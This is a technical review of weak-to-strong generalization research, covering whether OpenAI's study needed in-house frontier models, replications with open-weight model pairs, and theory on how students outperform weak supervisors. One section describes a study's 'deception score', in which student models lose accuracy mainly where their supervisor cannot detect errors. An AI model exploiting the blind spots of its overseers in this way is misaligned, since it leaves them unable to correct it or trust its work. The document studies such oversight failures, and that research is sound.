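Researchers can test the confidence loss without an in-house model if they have another model whose parameters they can modify. Anyone who can download a model's weights can train it with whatever loss they like. EleutherAI tested the confidence loss this way, and Burns and colleagues included the loss in the code they released. Developers can also share private models with selected outsiders. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes a programme that has given some outside researchers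 access to the company's model Claude since 2022, before Claude was on sale. For outsiders to test the confidence loss on a private model, though, the developer would have to let them change the training process, not just send the model prompts.

### What outsiders had in December 2023

Open weights are useful for this kind of study only if the model is capable enough, and in December 2023 no open base model was generally considered as capable as GPT-4. Outside researchers could study a narrow range of larger models or a wide range of small ones. Meta's Llama 2 family ranged from seven to 70 billion parameters, but all its models were trained on about the same amount of text, so the largest had only about ten times the training compute of the smallest. The public Pythia family ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but even its largest model was far weaker than GPT-4.

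The case for in-house models is strongest when this premise is combined with the others. To see the confidence loss reach a PGR of nearly 0.8 in December 2023, a researcher needed a student at about the level of GPT-4, a far smaller supervisor, preferably from the same family, and the freedom to change the training loss. OpenAI had all of these. A few other developers may have had something similar, but academic groups working with public models did not. In-house access therefore seems to have been necessary for this result at that time.

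That conclusion, however, depends on which models were public in one particular month, and it gets weaker whenever someone releases a stronger open model. In-house access let OpenAI report the result earlier than outsiders could have, by however long open models took to catch up. Reporting it early was somewhat useful, because other researchers could learn which methods to try again later. But the conclusion never applied to the basic finding that students outperform their supervisors, which also appeared in small models.

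"Comparable" is also vague. A student somewhat weaker than GPT-4 might have been enough to show that the confidence loss becomes helpful as the gap grows, even if its PGR stayed well below 0.8. Someone who thinks the discovery required GPT-4 itself would need to show that smaller students don't benefit from the loss, not just that GPT-4 benefits most.

### The private preference data

Outsiders could not have repeated OpenAI's reward-modelling experiments, even with an open model as capable as GPT-4, because they did not have the private ChatGPT comparison data. In a talk previewing the paper, Burns and colleagues described reward modelling as arguably more important to them than the language tasks. Someone with the data could have repeated a lot of the reward-modelling work using a much smaller model, since even the students that received generative fine-tuning used at most about a hundredth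 of GPT-4's compute.

The procedure itself does not require ChatGPT data. A reward model M gives a score to each reply c in a dialogue d, and the supervisor's weak label for a pair of replies is

σ(M(d, c₂) − M(d, c₁))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If the supervisor scores the first reply at 1 and the second at 2, the label is σ(1), or a 73% chance that a person would prefer the second. Any collection of paired replies with human preferences will do, and such collections are public.

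Researchers cannot tell from public data whether OpenAI's low performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.1 was due to reward modelling in general or to something about its own data mixture, such as disagreement among the raters. The general explanation would become more likely if students also did badly on several public datasets, but if they did well, the difference from OpenAI's result could be due to the data, the models or both.

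Outsiders could even improve on one part of the original experiment. Burns and colleagues suggest that future studies collect replies for generative fine-tuning only from weaker models, to exclude replies better than the supervisor could write. A researcher could do that with small open models, and would then know which model wrote every reply.

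## The case that smaller or public models would have sufficed

The best evidence that the study did not need in-house frontier models is in its own paper, where Burns and colleagues write that the problem "can be studied with any pair of weak and strong models", without access to expensive state-of-the-art ones. They add that experiments are quick because people don't have to supply labels.

Anyone can carry out the three training runs with "any pair" of models of unequal ability. It is less clear whether any pair gives an informative answer, because a small gap makes PGR noisy and a single pair cannot show a trend. Showing a trend requires models of several sizes, but not necessarily a frontier model. The public Pythia family came in eight sizes, which makes 28 pairs of a smaller supervisor and a larger student. All eight trained on the same amount of text, so the largest (12 billion parameters)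 used about 170 times as much compute as the smallest (70 million). A researcher in 2023 could therefore have drawn the same kinds of curves as OpenAI, over about two orders of magnitude of compute instead of seven.

### Older teacher-student research

Training one model on another's answers was routine long before 2023. In knowledge distillation, a small model learns from a large one's predictions, usually because the small one takes less compute to run. In semi-supervised learning, a teacher trained on a few labelled examples labels many more for a student. Burns and colleagues cite both as forerunners, along with two papers from 2018 and 2020 in which the student was at least as capable as its teacher. Those students started from random parameters and had access to correct labels. Burns and colleagues started from pretrained students, removed the correct labels and made the capability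 gap between the models much larger, but only the larger gap benefits from a very large model.

The confidence loss is also closely related to two published methods. A 2004 method by Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio rewards a model for confident predictions on unlabelled data, and a 2014 method copes with wrong labels by mixing them with the model's own predictions. The surprising result that students have trouble copying their supervisors' mistakes had a precedent in two earlier papers on distillation, which reported that models struggle to match other models' predictions even when they are large enough to do so.

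The alignment side of the design also had a public precedent. Burns and colleagues compare their setup to "sandwiching", a 2021 proposal in which non-experts try to get good work out of a model that knows more than they do, and experts then judge the result. The weak-to-strong design replaces the non-experts with a small model and the experts with an answer key. In 2022, Sam Bowman published an essay asking when researchers could test such protocols without human participants. Someone who knew this literature could have thought of the 2023 experiment without access to GPT-4.

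### Methods developed below GPT-4's scale

GPT-4 played little part in developing the methods either, since Burns and colleagues tuned them only on smaller models. They chose the hyperparameters (settings such as the weight α in the confidence loss) using eight of the 22 language datasets. The paper identifies the eight by their numbers in the plots, so readers can check whether the methods worked equally well on the other 14.

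The largest students used an α of 0.75 instead of the 0.5 used for the others, which doesn't fully fit this account. The paper does not explain how the team chose that value while keeping GPT-4 out of the tuning. They may have chosen it on the next-largest models, or guessed that a more capable student deserved more trust.

Much of the early work did not involve fine-tuning whole models at all. It used linear probes instead. When a model processes a question x, its last layer produces a list of d numbers, h(x). A linear probe turns that list into a probability:

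p(x) = σ(w · h(x) + b)

Here w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and σ again converts the result into a probability. Training the probe adjusts only w and b and leaves the language model frozen. Llama 2's seven-billion-parameter model has d = 4,096, so a probe on it has 4,097 adjustable numbers, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts all seven billion. The model also has to process each question only once, because the researcher can store the resulting lists and use them to try different losses with very little computation.

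In the probing version of the experiment, Burns and colleagues froze both models. They trained a probe on the small model with correct labels, then used that probe's predictions as labels to train a probe on the large model. The large model's accuracy was lower than with fine-tuning, but the trends with model size looked similar on the eight datasets they plotted. The first positive results for the confidence loss and bootstrapping came from probes.

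Results from probes did not always hold under full fine-tuning. The team also tried simpler loss terms that push the student's probability p away from 0.5, such as −(p − 0.5)². These helped in early probing experiments but generally did worse than the confidence loss under full fine-tuning. A group that used only probes might therefore have picked the worse loss. To choose correctly, it would have needed to fine-tune some models, though not necessarily one as large as GPT-4.

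Without GPT-4 as a final test, the paper would have lacked its most striking measurements but could have used the same design and methods. Several of its explanatory experiments would also still have been possible. For instance, the test with artificial supervisors required only a mid-sized model.

Linear probes, bootstrapping and the confidence loss work the same way on any model whose parameters the researcher has. But OpenAI's smaller models were private too, so it is unclear whether public models would have been capable enough for the development work.

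### An experiment with public models only

The image experiment, in which AlexNet supervised two DINO models, avoids this problem because every model in it was public. The DINO models came out in 2021, so anyone with a modest computing budget could have run the experiment two years before OpenAI published it.

The task was ImageNet, in which a model has to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate, so roughly 17,000 of the 40,000 labels it gave the students were probably wrong. Burns and colleagues kept another 10,000 images for testing.

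For the ResNet-50 student, PGR is

(60.7 − 56.6) / (63.7 − 56.6) = 4.1 / 7.1 ≈ 0.58

The ViT-B/8 student gained 7.6 of a possible 18.3 points, which is a PGR of 0.42.

With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point from sampling alone, far smaller than the gains of 4.1 and 7.6 points. A half-point error in the student's accuracy would change the first PGR by about 0.07 and the second by about 0.03.

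These PGRs are well above the 0.1 that OpenAI's in-house models reached on reward modelling, and similar to the naive results for its largest students on language tasks. The tasks have little in common, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that a substantial effect can appear without a frontier model or even a language model.

The image experiment also avoids pretraining leakage, because the DINO models were pretrained without labels. But for the language tasks, Burns and colleagues thought GPT-4's pretraining text was highly likely to contain questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their science datasets.

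The image experiment is narrow, with one supervisor and two students, and the paper reports only naive training for them. The students also trained for different numbers of passes over the data, 20 for ResNet-50 and five for ViT-B/8, which is another reason not to attribute the difference between their PGRs to size.

### Code and grants for outsiders

OpenAI evidently expected other people to continue the work with their own models. In the announcement, Burns and colleagues released code "to make it easy to get started" with weak-to-strong experiments. The code reimplements the yes-or-no version of the experiment for public language models such as GPT-2, offers the confidence loss as an option, and includes a separate program for AlexNet and DINO. The team warns that the settings are not exactly those of the paper, but says that in their experience the results are qualitatively similar when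 the gap in model size is large and the experiment is repeated with several random seeds.

*Getting started with AI alignment research*, a guide for beginners, describes running the experiment on one rented graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, using the two smallest GPT-2 models and changing a single line of code to suit newer software. The student scored 65.5%, against 65.0% for its supervisor and 69.9% for its ceiling, a PGR of about 0.1. A half-point gain in a single run could easily be chance, and the two models are close in size, so this run shows how little hardware the experiment needs but is not good evidence about weak-to-strong generalization.

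OpenAI's grant programme also suggests that researchers could study the problem without a frontier model. *Superalignment Fast Grants*, run in partnership with Eric Schmidt, offered $10 million in total. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million each. Graduate students could apply for a $150,000 fellowship, which included $75,000 for computing and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. The programme covered the alignment of superhuman AI in general, but weak-to-strong generalization came first on its list of research directions. The announcement did not mention access to the GPT-4 family. OpenAI would have had little reason to invite students to work on the problem if only the owner of a frontier model could make progress on it.

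That does not settle what the original study needed. A company can believe that outsiders will contribute usefully to a field and also that its own large models were needed to start it. OpenAI also wanted to attract researchers, which gave it a reason to describe the problem as accessible.

### What outsiders cannot check

Using in-house models also made the published results harder to verify. Burns and colleagues name all 22 language datasets in a table, but their plots label the datasets only by number, so nobody outside OpenAI can match a particular curve to its dataset.

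This matters most where the methods failed. In their 2024 talk, Burns and colleagues said that the confidence loss had negative results on about two or three of the 22 datasets, mostly ones where larger models did not steadily improve even with correct labels. Four of the datasets test ethical judgement, and failures on those would be much more worrying for a method meant to help with alignment than failures on grammar or word meanings. Outsiders can't tell from the published curves which datasets had the negative results. Finding similar failures in public models could suggest an answer but would not confirm it.

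Expressing compute as a fraction of GPT-4's also makes it hard to place a public model on the plots. Llama 2's largest model has 70 billion parameters and trained on two trillion tokens, so it used about 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 operations. That puts it at 8% on OpenAI's scale if GPT-4 used 10^25 operations, but at less than 2% if GPT-4 used 5 × 10^25. The difference is small on an axis that covers seven orders of magnitude, but it is more of a problem for someone trying to find the size at which the confidence loss starts to help rather than harm.

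Public models would have avoided most of these problems. Pythia's developers published its training text as well as its parameters, so researchers can search that text for the test questions and measure the leakage, whereas readers of OpenAI's study have only OpenAI's estimate. Other groups can also rerun the same models and look for mistakes. A smaller effect that others can check may be more useful to the field than a larger one that only OpenAI can examine.

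### Running the experiment and obtaining its results

A defender of in-house models can accept nearly all of this. The older literature, the probes and the image experiment show that outsiders could have devised the study and seen students outperform their supervisors, but not that they could have obtained its large-scale results. A researcher with Pythia could have drawn a curve over two orders of magnitude, but could not have known whether it would continue, flatten or turn downwards over the next five. Language tasks and chess showed opposite trends, so guessing would have been risky.

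The same reply applies to the shortcuts. Burns and colleagues could report that probes followed the same trends as fine-tuning because they had done both. A group that could run only probes would have had to assume this. The final test also required access to GPT-4.

Part of the defence is that a group with only small models might well have given up on the confidence loss. The way the OpenAI team worked weakens this argument. They developed the loss without tuning it on GPT-4, so something at a smaller scale must have persuaded them to keep going. It may have been the probing results, in which case a group with public models might have found the same encouragement. It may also have been a benefit already visible in models somewhat below GPT-4, but few outsiders in 2023 had anything comparable to a model with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The paper does not report the model size at which the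 benefit first appeared during development, so either explanation is possible.

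## Whether open-weight pairs reproduce the basic effect

Public models reproduce the basic effect, though not with every pair or training method. The closest match to OpenAI's language experiments is from EleutherAI, which in 2024 used Alibaba's Qwen1.5 with half a billion parameters to supervise Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on every dataset where there was room for improvement. In most later experiments with other pairs, the student also beat its supervisor, but in some it did worse, occasionally by more than chance could explain.

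### Qwen supervising Llama

EleutherAI used OpenAI's 22 language datasets, plus a second version of the SciQ science questions and two other datasets. As in OpenAI's design, the student trained only on weak labels, and the researchers also used weak labels to decide when to stop training.

To save memory, the researchers did not adjust all of Llama's parameters. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each weight matrix W in the model and trains a small correction to it:

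W′ = W + BA

If W is d × d, then B is d × r and A is r × d, so the correction has 2dr adjustable numbers instead of d². With d = 4,096 and rank r = 8, as in this experiment, the correction has about 65,500 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A later test suggests that the exact rank matters little. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* halved the rank from 16 to 8 for one pair of Llama models, and the student's lead over its supervisor changed from 1.7 points to 1.5. But the test did not include full fine-tuning, which OpenAI used, so the low rank may still have helped Llama by leaving it too little freedom to copy Qwen's errors.

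EleutherAI also scored its models by ROC AUC, whereas OpenAI used accuracy. ROC AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy depends on the threshold for counting an answer as right, but ROC AUC depends only on the ranking, so a student's general bias towards "right" doesn't lower its score. A PGR based on ROC AUC is not directly comparable with OpenAI's figures.

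PGR was above zero on all 21 datasets that remained after the researchers dropped four with no measurable gap. If students had been as likely to finish below their supervisors as above them, the chance of finishing above on all 21 would have been about one in two million. The datasets are not fully independent, since SciQ appears twice, but luck is not a plausible explanation. The count does not measure the size of the effect, since a PGR of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.9.

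Three of the four dropped datasets test ethical judgement, and the fourth, OpenBookQA, contains school-level science questions. It is surprising that a model with half a billion parameters could rank the answers almost perfectly on any of them. The yes-or-no versions of these datasets may contain some giveaway that lets a model find the right answer without understanding the question. EleutherAI does not discuss the cause, but it was right to drop them whether or not this is the cause.

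Qwen and Llama come from different developers, so the effect cannot depend on the two models sharing an architecture and a pretraining dataset, as OpenAI's models did. The two datasets presumably overlap, though, because both developers drew heavily on public web text. The result is therefore weaker evidence about supervisors, such as people, who learned from something quite different.

EleutherAI used the confidence loss by default, with its weight α at 0.5, so the 21 successes come from students that were encouraged somewhat to trust their own predictions. This complicates the comparison with OpenAI's naive fine-tuning, although EleutherAI's tests of different losses suggest that the confidence loss made little difference.

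### Sixteen wins out of 21

Students trained with the confidence loss did better than those trained with the ordinary loss on 16 of the 21 datasets, but EleutherAI called the evidence for a benefit weak. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average difference is above zero, gave p = 0.135. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences and so gives less weight to extreme ones, gave p = 0.079. These are the probabilities of seeing an advantage at least this large if the loss made no real difference, and researchers usually want them below 0.05.

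Counting wins alone would give a more favourable answer, since a fair coin lands heads 16 or more times in 21 tosses only about 1.3% of the time. The other two tests give weaker evidence of an improvement because they also take the size of each difference into account, which implies that the five losses were generally larger than the 16 wins. On a new dataset at this scale, the confidence loss could be expected to bring a small improvement more often than not, with some risk of a larger setback.

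Results from other open pairs are no more encouraging. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), GPT-2 supervised four newer language models, and the confidence loss gave a slightly lower average PGR than naive fine-tuning for all four. For all four of the paper's image pairs, it gave a higher PGR, by between 0.2 and 8 percentage points. For the reward models in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the confidence loss was ahead in six of 12 cases. All of these students had at most about eight billion parameters, and OpenAI saw the large benefit only in much bigger ones.

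EleutherAI tried two other losses. One replaces the student's rounded prediction with its unrounded one, which turns the added term into a penalty on uncertainty:

L(f) = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · H(f(x))

Here H is entropy, which is highest when the student gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and zero when it is certain. The other keeps the ordinary loss but skips questions the student is already confident about, so that the supervisor's labels for those questions don't push it away from its answers. Neither was convincingly better than ordinary training.

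The team also tried replacing the supervisor's labels with the student's own answers and training a fresh copy of Llama on them. If the student is more accurate than its supervisor on the training questions, its answers should make better labels, and the new copy might do better still. However, a copy that imitated those labels perfectly would only match the first student. Two rounds of relabelling did not consistently improve performance. Unlike OpenAI's bootstrapping on chess, this procedure uses the same model at every step, so later students start with no more knowledge than the first.

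The last group of experiments used probes on the middle layer of the untrained student. A linear probe learned to predict the supervisor's labels from Llama's internal representations. A second probe found the 50 training questions with the most similar representations and based its prediction on their weak labels. These simple methods were meant to pick up whatever distinction was already most prominent in Llama and miss the supervisor's quirks. EleutherAI used the probes to answer the test questions directly, to write new labels for the student, and to throw out the 10% of training examples on which probe and supervisor disagreed most. All three approaches did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the probes occasionally did better on a particular dataset.

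EleutherAI concluded from these failures that ordinary training may already draw out nearly everything the strong model knows about the tasks. This could explain why nothing helped, but the evidence for it is indirect. The strong model may instead have known more than these particular methods could draw out.

### Twelve more pairs, and some weaker ones

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, followed EleutherAI's set-up with more models. They paired each of four supervisors with one to three billion parameters with each of three students with seven to nine billion, and ran all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language datasets. These are the average accuracies over the 180 runs:

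| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The average student closed 3.3 points of a 7.1-point gap, a PGR of about 0.46. This is close to OpenAI's result for large students with naive fine-tuning, although Goel and colleagues used the confidence loss. A PGR computed from averages can also differ from the average of the separate PGRs, especially if a few datasets have small gaps.

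Before training, the large student models were four points less accurate than their small supervisors, which had already learned the task from correct labels. After learning from these supervisors, the students were more accurate than they were, which the students could not have achieved by simply keeping their original answers.

The remaining 3.8-point gap below the ceiling also bears on EleutherAI's suggestion that ordinary training elicits nearly all of the student's capabilities. Either training failed to elicit some capabilities these students already had, or training on correct labels gave the ceiling models new ones. Average accuracies can't distinguish between these explanations.

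PGR was lower when researchers used GPT-2 as the supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports averages of 0.30 for a Qwen2.5 7B student, 0.11 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.03 for Llama 3.2 1B. All are positive, but an effect of 0.03 would be hard to notice in any one experiment.

The same comparison also failed to reproduce the results of Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong, a follow-up method that combines the labels of several weak supervisors. Its inventors had reported a PGR of about 0.42, but with these four language pairs its average PGR was between −1.1 and −3.4, meaning the students were far worse than their supervisors. Poor tuning may be partly responsible, since the comparison comes from a paper that proposes a rival method, and researchers have less reason to tune a competitor's method carefully than their own.

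The effect is hard to detect in the smallest models. In the hobbyist run of OpenAI's code on one rented graphics card, GPT-2 Medium beat its GPT-2 supervisor by only half a point. The same run included two checks in which a model trained on labels from another copy of itself, so its score should have barely changed. GPT-2 gained 0.2 points and GPT-2 Medium lost 1.0. The half-point lead is therefore well within the noise, and the run neither supports nor contradicts the effect.

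Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) report in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* that the effect is widespread in those three areas. The study's earlier version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization beyond Accuracy* (2024), used GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium for the safety and legal tasks. The finding is useful because it shows that the effect can appear on tasks closer to alignment than grammar or trivia are. But when two models are so similar in ability, such results need repeated runs before they count as strong evidence.

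### Students that fell below their supervisors

The least favourable results for language tasks come from *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024). Guo and Yang trained four pairs built from Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 on four tasks: choosing a sensible ending for a sentence (HellaSwag), exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU), everyday moral judgements (ETHICS) and school mathematics (GSM8K). With naive fine-tuning, the student beat its supervisor in only nine of the 16 combinations of pair and task.

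MMLU accounts for four of the nine, with PGRs from 0.22 to 0.55. On ETHICS, every student did much worse than its supervisor:

| Supervisor → student | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | 79.0% | 67.2% | 84.2% |
| Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 60.5% | 86.5% |
| Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 86.5% |

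Something other than imitation must have gone wrong during training, because a student that copied all of its supervisor's mistakes would have tied with it, and these students finished 6 to 22 points behind. Guo and Yang had the models write their answers as text with a short explanation, so the student trained on the supervisor's wording rather than its probabilities. They also used the same training settings for every pair and task, with three passes over the data. Any of these choices may have contributed, but the paper does not test them separately.

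The researchers asked the supervisor each question several times, changing the wording or the order of the answer options, and kept only the half of the questions on which its answers varied least. When they trained the students on the same amount of data as before, but from this more reliable half, all four ETHICS students improved. Those supervised by Llama 2 scored between 80.4% and 81.6%, just above their supervisor. Across all 16 combinations, the number of students that beat their supervisors rose from nine to 12.

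OpenAI had found that keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels stopped helping once the labels were 70 to 80% accurate. The ETHICS labels came from supervisors that scored 79% and 89% on the test, yet filtering helped a lot. The filter may have removed labels that depended on the order of the options, the sort of simple pattern that a student picks up quickly. Or the naive runs may have been poor, which left a lot of room for any change to improve them. A weak naive result is less surprising in a paper that proposes an improvement, where it serves as the baseline, than in a study designed only to reproduce the effect.

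The mathematics results are weak evidence either way. Guo and Yang asked for the number before the explanation, so the models couldn't write out their working before answering, and Llama 2 7B solved only 5.8% of the problems. Its larger student solved 6.2%, and the ceiling was 7.4%. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the student's PGR of 0.24 reflects a gain of about five problems.

For Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the labels "weak" and "strong" are doubtful. On HellaSwag the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling 89.1%, and on ETHICS the supervisor led by almost three points. Guo and Yang leave PGR blank in these cases. On HellaSwag, the naive student scored 86.6%, worse than both, but would have a PGR of 9.3, while the student trained with the full version of the filtering method scored 90.0%, better than both, but would have a PGR of −2. A slightly larger and newer model is not always stronger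 on a given task, so anyone who picks a public pair should check that a gap exists before calculating how much of it the student recovered.

### Reward modelling on public data

OpenAI's poor results on reward modelling could be due to the task or to its private ChatGPT data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, from May 2026, offers the best public comparison so far. It covers six datasets of human or AI preferences, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, with two pairs of models and three random seeds for each. Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B supervised Qwen3 8B.

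The naive Llama student beat its supervisor on all six datasets. Its PGR ranged from 0.32 to 1.46, with a median of 0.86, compared with about 0.1 in OpenAI's experiments. The accuracy gains were closer, at an average of 2.6 points for the Llama student and about one point for a PGR of 0.1 at OpenAI. The Llama gaps were only two to five points wide, so a modest gain could close most of a gap.

The Qwen student beat its supervisor on only three of the six datasets and was 0.2 points worse on average. The gap between supervisor and ceiling, calculated by dividing each gain by its PGR, was less than one point on four of the datasets. Those gaps are too small for PGR to be meaningful, and its values there range from −0.89 to about 10. On the other two datasets, where the gaps were about three points and PGR is slightly more reliable, it was −0.88 and −0.19. This is the clearest null result among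 the recent experiments because the experiment repeated each run and used the same data and training procedure that worked for Llama.

Reward modelling therefore does not always produce low PGR, but success with one open pair does not predict success with another. The Llama models were also the "Instruct" versions, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, so they may have already learned which replies people prefer. OpenAI started with base models and found that PGR rose if it trained them on ChatGPT conversations first. A fairer test of OpenAI's result would use base models with a wider gap between them.

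*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* is mainly about how reward models trained on one dataset perform on another. The paper stresses how fragile the students are, but in 22 of 24 such transfers, the naive student was still more accurate than its supervisor on the unfamiliar data. On average, the student fell 6.4 points short of the ceiling there, compared with 1.0 point on familiar data. The paper attributes only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points to the weak labels, because a student trained on correct labels from the original dataset also transferred badly.

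An earlier study, *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024), trained smaller reward models on CAI-Harmless, a public dataset in which the preferred reply is the less harmful one. The models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of Meta's OPT models, the largest with 6.7 billion parameters. Supervisor and student each trained for one pass on 4,000 comparisons and were tested on another 4,000. Students beat their supervisors in most cases. The researchers ran each experiment only once because of the cost, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single result.

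The effect became much less reliable when Yang and colleagues switched to preference optimization, which trains a chatbot to favour preferred replies without using a reward model. Students supervised by the two smallest GPT-2 models did worse than their supervisors, and results with stronger supervisors were still inconsistent. The student learned only which reply the supervisor chose, not the probability the supervisor assigned to it. Before that, it trained on the text of the chosen replies, including the bad choices. This procedure is closer than yes-or-no classification to how developers train real assistants, so the failure is more worrying than its small scale suggests.

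Yang and colleagues also examined where a student makes mistakes. They gave the student a second goal that conflicted with harmlessness, such as an extra loss that rewarded it for preferring the harmful reply. They then collected the test cases that the student got right without the conflict but wrong with it. Their deception score is the share of these cases on which a model trained on correct labels was confident but the supervisor was not. The score was around 0.2 or higher for every pair, exceeded 0.5 for some students of the smallest GPT-2, and rose as the gap between the models widened.

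"Deception" is too strong a word for this result. When the supervisor's confidence is low, its label is close to 0.5 and gives the student only a weak push towards the right answer, so a conflicting loss can change the student's answer in those cases first. That would happen even if the student had no information about its supervisor's knowledge. Yang and colleagues reply that the score rises faster than the number of such cases, and that it stays high in preference optimization, where the student isn't given probabilities. But a supervisor with low confidence also chooses the wrong reply more often, which weakens the second point. Whatever the cause, a student can be more accurate than its supervisor on average and still lose accuracy mainly in the cases where the supervisor is least able to detect errors.

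The table gives PGR for the public pairs. All students trained with the ordinary loss unless the last column mentions the confidence loss.

| Source | Supervisor → student | Task | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | Qwen1.5 0.5B → Llama 3 8B | 21 language datasets | Above 0 on all 21 (confidence loss) |
| Goel and colleagues | 12 pairs, 1–3B → 7–9B | 15 language datasets | 0.46, from average accuracies (confidence loss) |
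| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | GPT-2 → Qwen2.5 0.5B; 7B | Average over experiments | 0.11; 0.30 |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* | GPT-2 → Llama 3.2 1B; Llama 3.1 8B | Average over experiments | 0.03; 0.17 |
| Hobbyist run of OpenAI's code | GPT-2 → GPT-2 Medium | Yes-or-no questions | 0.10, within noise |
| Guo and Yang | Llama 2 7B → Llama 2 13B | HellaSwag; MMLU; ETHICS; GSM8K | 0.21; 0.39; −2.25; 0.24 |
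| Guo and Yang | Llama 2 7B → Mistral 7B | Same four | 0.40; 0.55; −0.52; 0.01 |
| Guo and Yang | Llama 2 7B → Llama 3 8B | Same four | −0.17; 0.22; −2.44; 0.19 |
| Guo and Yang | Mistral 7B → Llama 3 8B | Same four | Invalid; 0.31; invalid; −2.43 |
| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | Llama 3.2 1B → Llama 3.1 8B | Reward modelling, six datasets | 0.32 to 1.46 |
| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | Qwen3 1.7B → Qwen3 8B | Reward modelling, six datasets | −0.89 to about 10; negative on three |
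| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 and OPT pairs | Reward modelling, CAI-Harmless | Student ahead in most cases |

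## What academic groups explained using open models

University researchers have explained much of weak-to-strong generalization without a frontier model, in one case using simulations that ran on a laptop. Burns and colleagues had proposed the elicitation hypothesis, that weak labels bring out what the student already knows, but they had no formula for how much a student should outperform its supervisor. Between 2024 and 2026, several groups tried to derive one or to identify the conditions the two models must meet for the effect to appear.

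### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

The best-known result is a theorem that Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur proved in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. It covers regression, in which a model predicts a number, such as a score for an essay. The distance between two sets of predictions is their average squared difference:

d(f, g) = average of (f(x) − g(x))²

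Write f* for the correct answers, f_w for the supervisor's predictions and f_sw for the student's predictions after training on f_w. The theorem is

d(f_sw, f*) ≤ d(f_w, f*) − d(f_sw, f_w)

The last term, the misfit, is the student's remaining error on the weak labels it trained on. The student's true error is therefore lower than its supervisor's by at least the misfit. If a student reproduces the weak labels perfectly, its misfit is zero and the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

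The theorem assumes that the student ends up with whichever of its available functions is closest to the weak labels. The available functions must form a convex set, meaning that a weighted average of any two is also available. Fine-tuning only the last linear layer of a frozen network meets this condition, because a weighted average of two linear functions is linear. The set must also include a function that gives the correct answers. The supervisor can be any function.

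Suppose the student has identical internal representations of two essays, so it has to give them the same score. Both essays deserve a 3, but the supervisor gives one a 5 and the other a 2. The student gets closest to these labels by giving both essays 3.5.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | (2² + 1²) / 2 | 2.5 |
| Student's error | (0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 | 0.25 |
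| Misfit | (1.5² + 1.5²) / 2 | 2.25 |

The improvement, 2.5 − 0.25, equals the misfit exactly. The student improved on the supervisor without detecting its mistake, because the student could not express a difference between the two essays and in this case there was none.

The proof represents each set of predictions as a point in a space with one dimension per question. Training moves the student to the point in its available set that is nearest to the supervisor. If the set is flat, like a line or a plane, the path from supervisor to student meets it at a right angle. The supervisor, the student and the truth therefore form a right triangle, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the result. If the set is convex with a curved edge, the angle can be wider than 90 degrees, which makes the improvement larger than the misfit.

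In practice the truth is rarely within the student's reach. Charikar and colleagues show that the inequality still holds approximately, with added error terms. One is proportional to √ε, where ε is the error of the best function available to the student, and the others shrink as the number of weak labels grows. For a linear student with plenty of data, the same geometry gives an exact formula. If f_c is the best available function, then

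gain = misfit − 2 × average of (f_w − f_sw)(f* − f_c)

The first bracket is what the student drops from the weak labels, and the second is the part of the truth that it cannot represent. If the weak labels contain correct information that the student cannot represent, the student drops it along with the mistakes, and its disagreement with the supervisor becomes a loss in accuracy. The researchers saw this in a simulation when they swapped the roles and used the better network to supervise the worse one. The misfit then matched the accuracy the student lost. A large misfit therefore indicates a gain only if the student has the better representation.

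The experiments needed very little computing power. In the main simulations, a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one on 100 artificial tasks, and the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. All the simulations finished within two hours on a 2021 MacBook Pro. For a more realistic test, the team trained MolBERT, a public model pretrained on molecules, to predict properties such as solubility, using much smaller networks of the same type as supervisors. These experiments took under six hours on two graphics cards with 8 gigabytes of memory each. The pattern also held for scoring school essays and French reviews of public services, where the largest student model had 335 million parameters.

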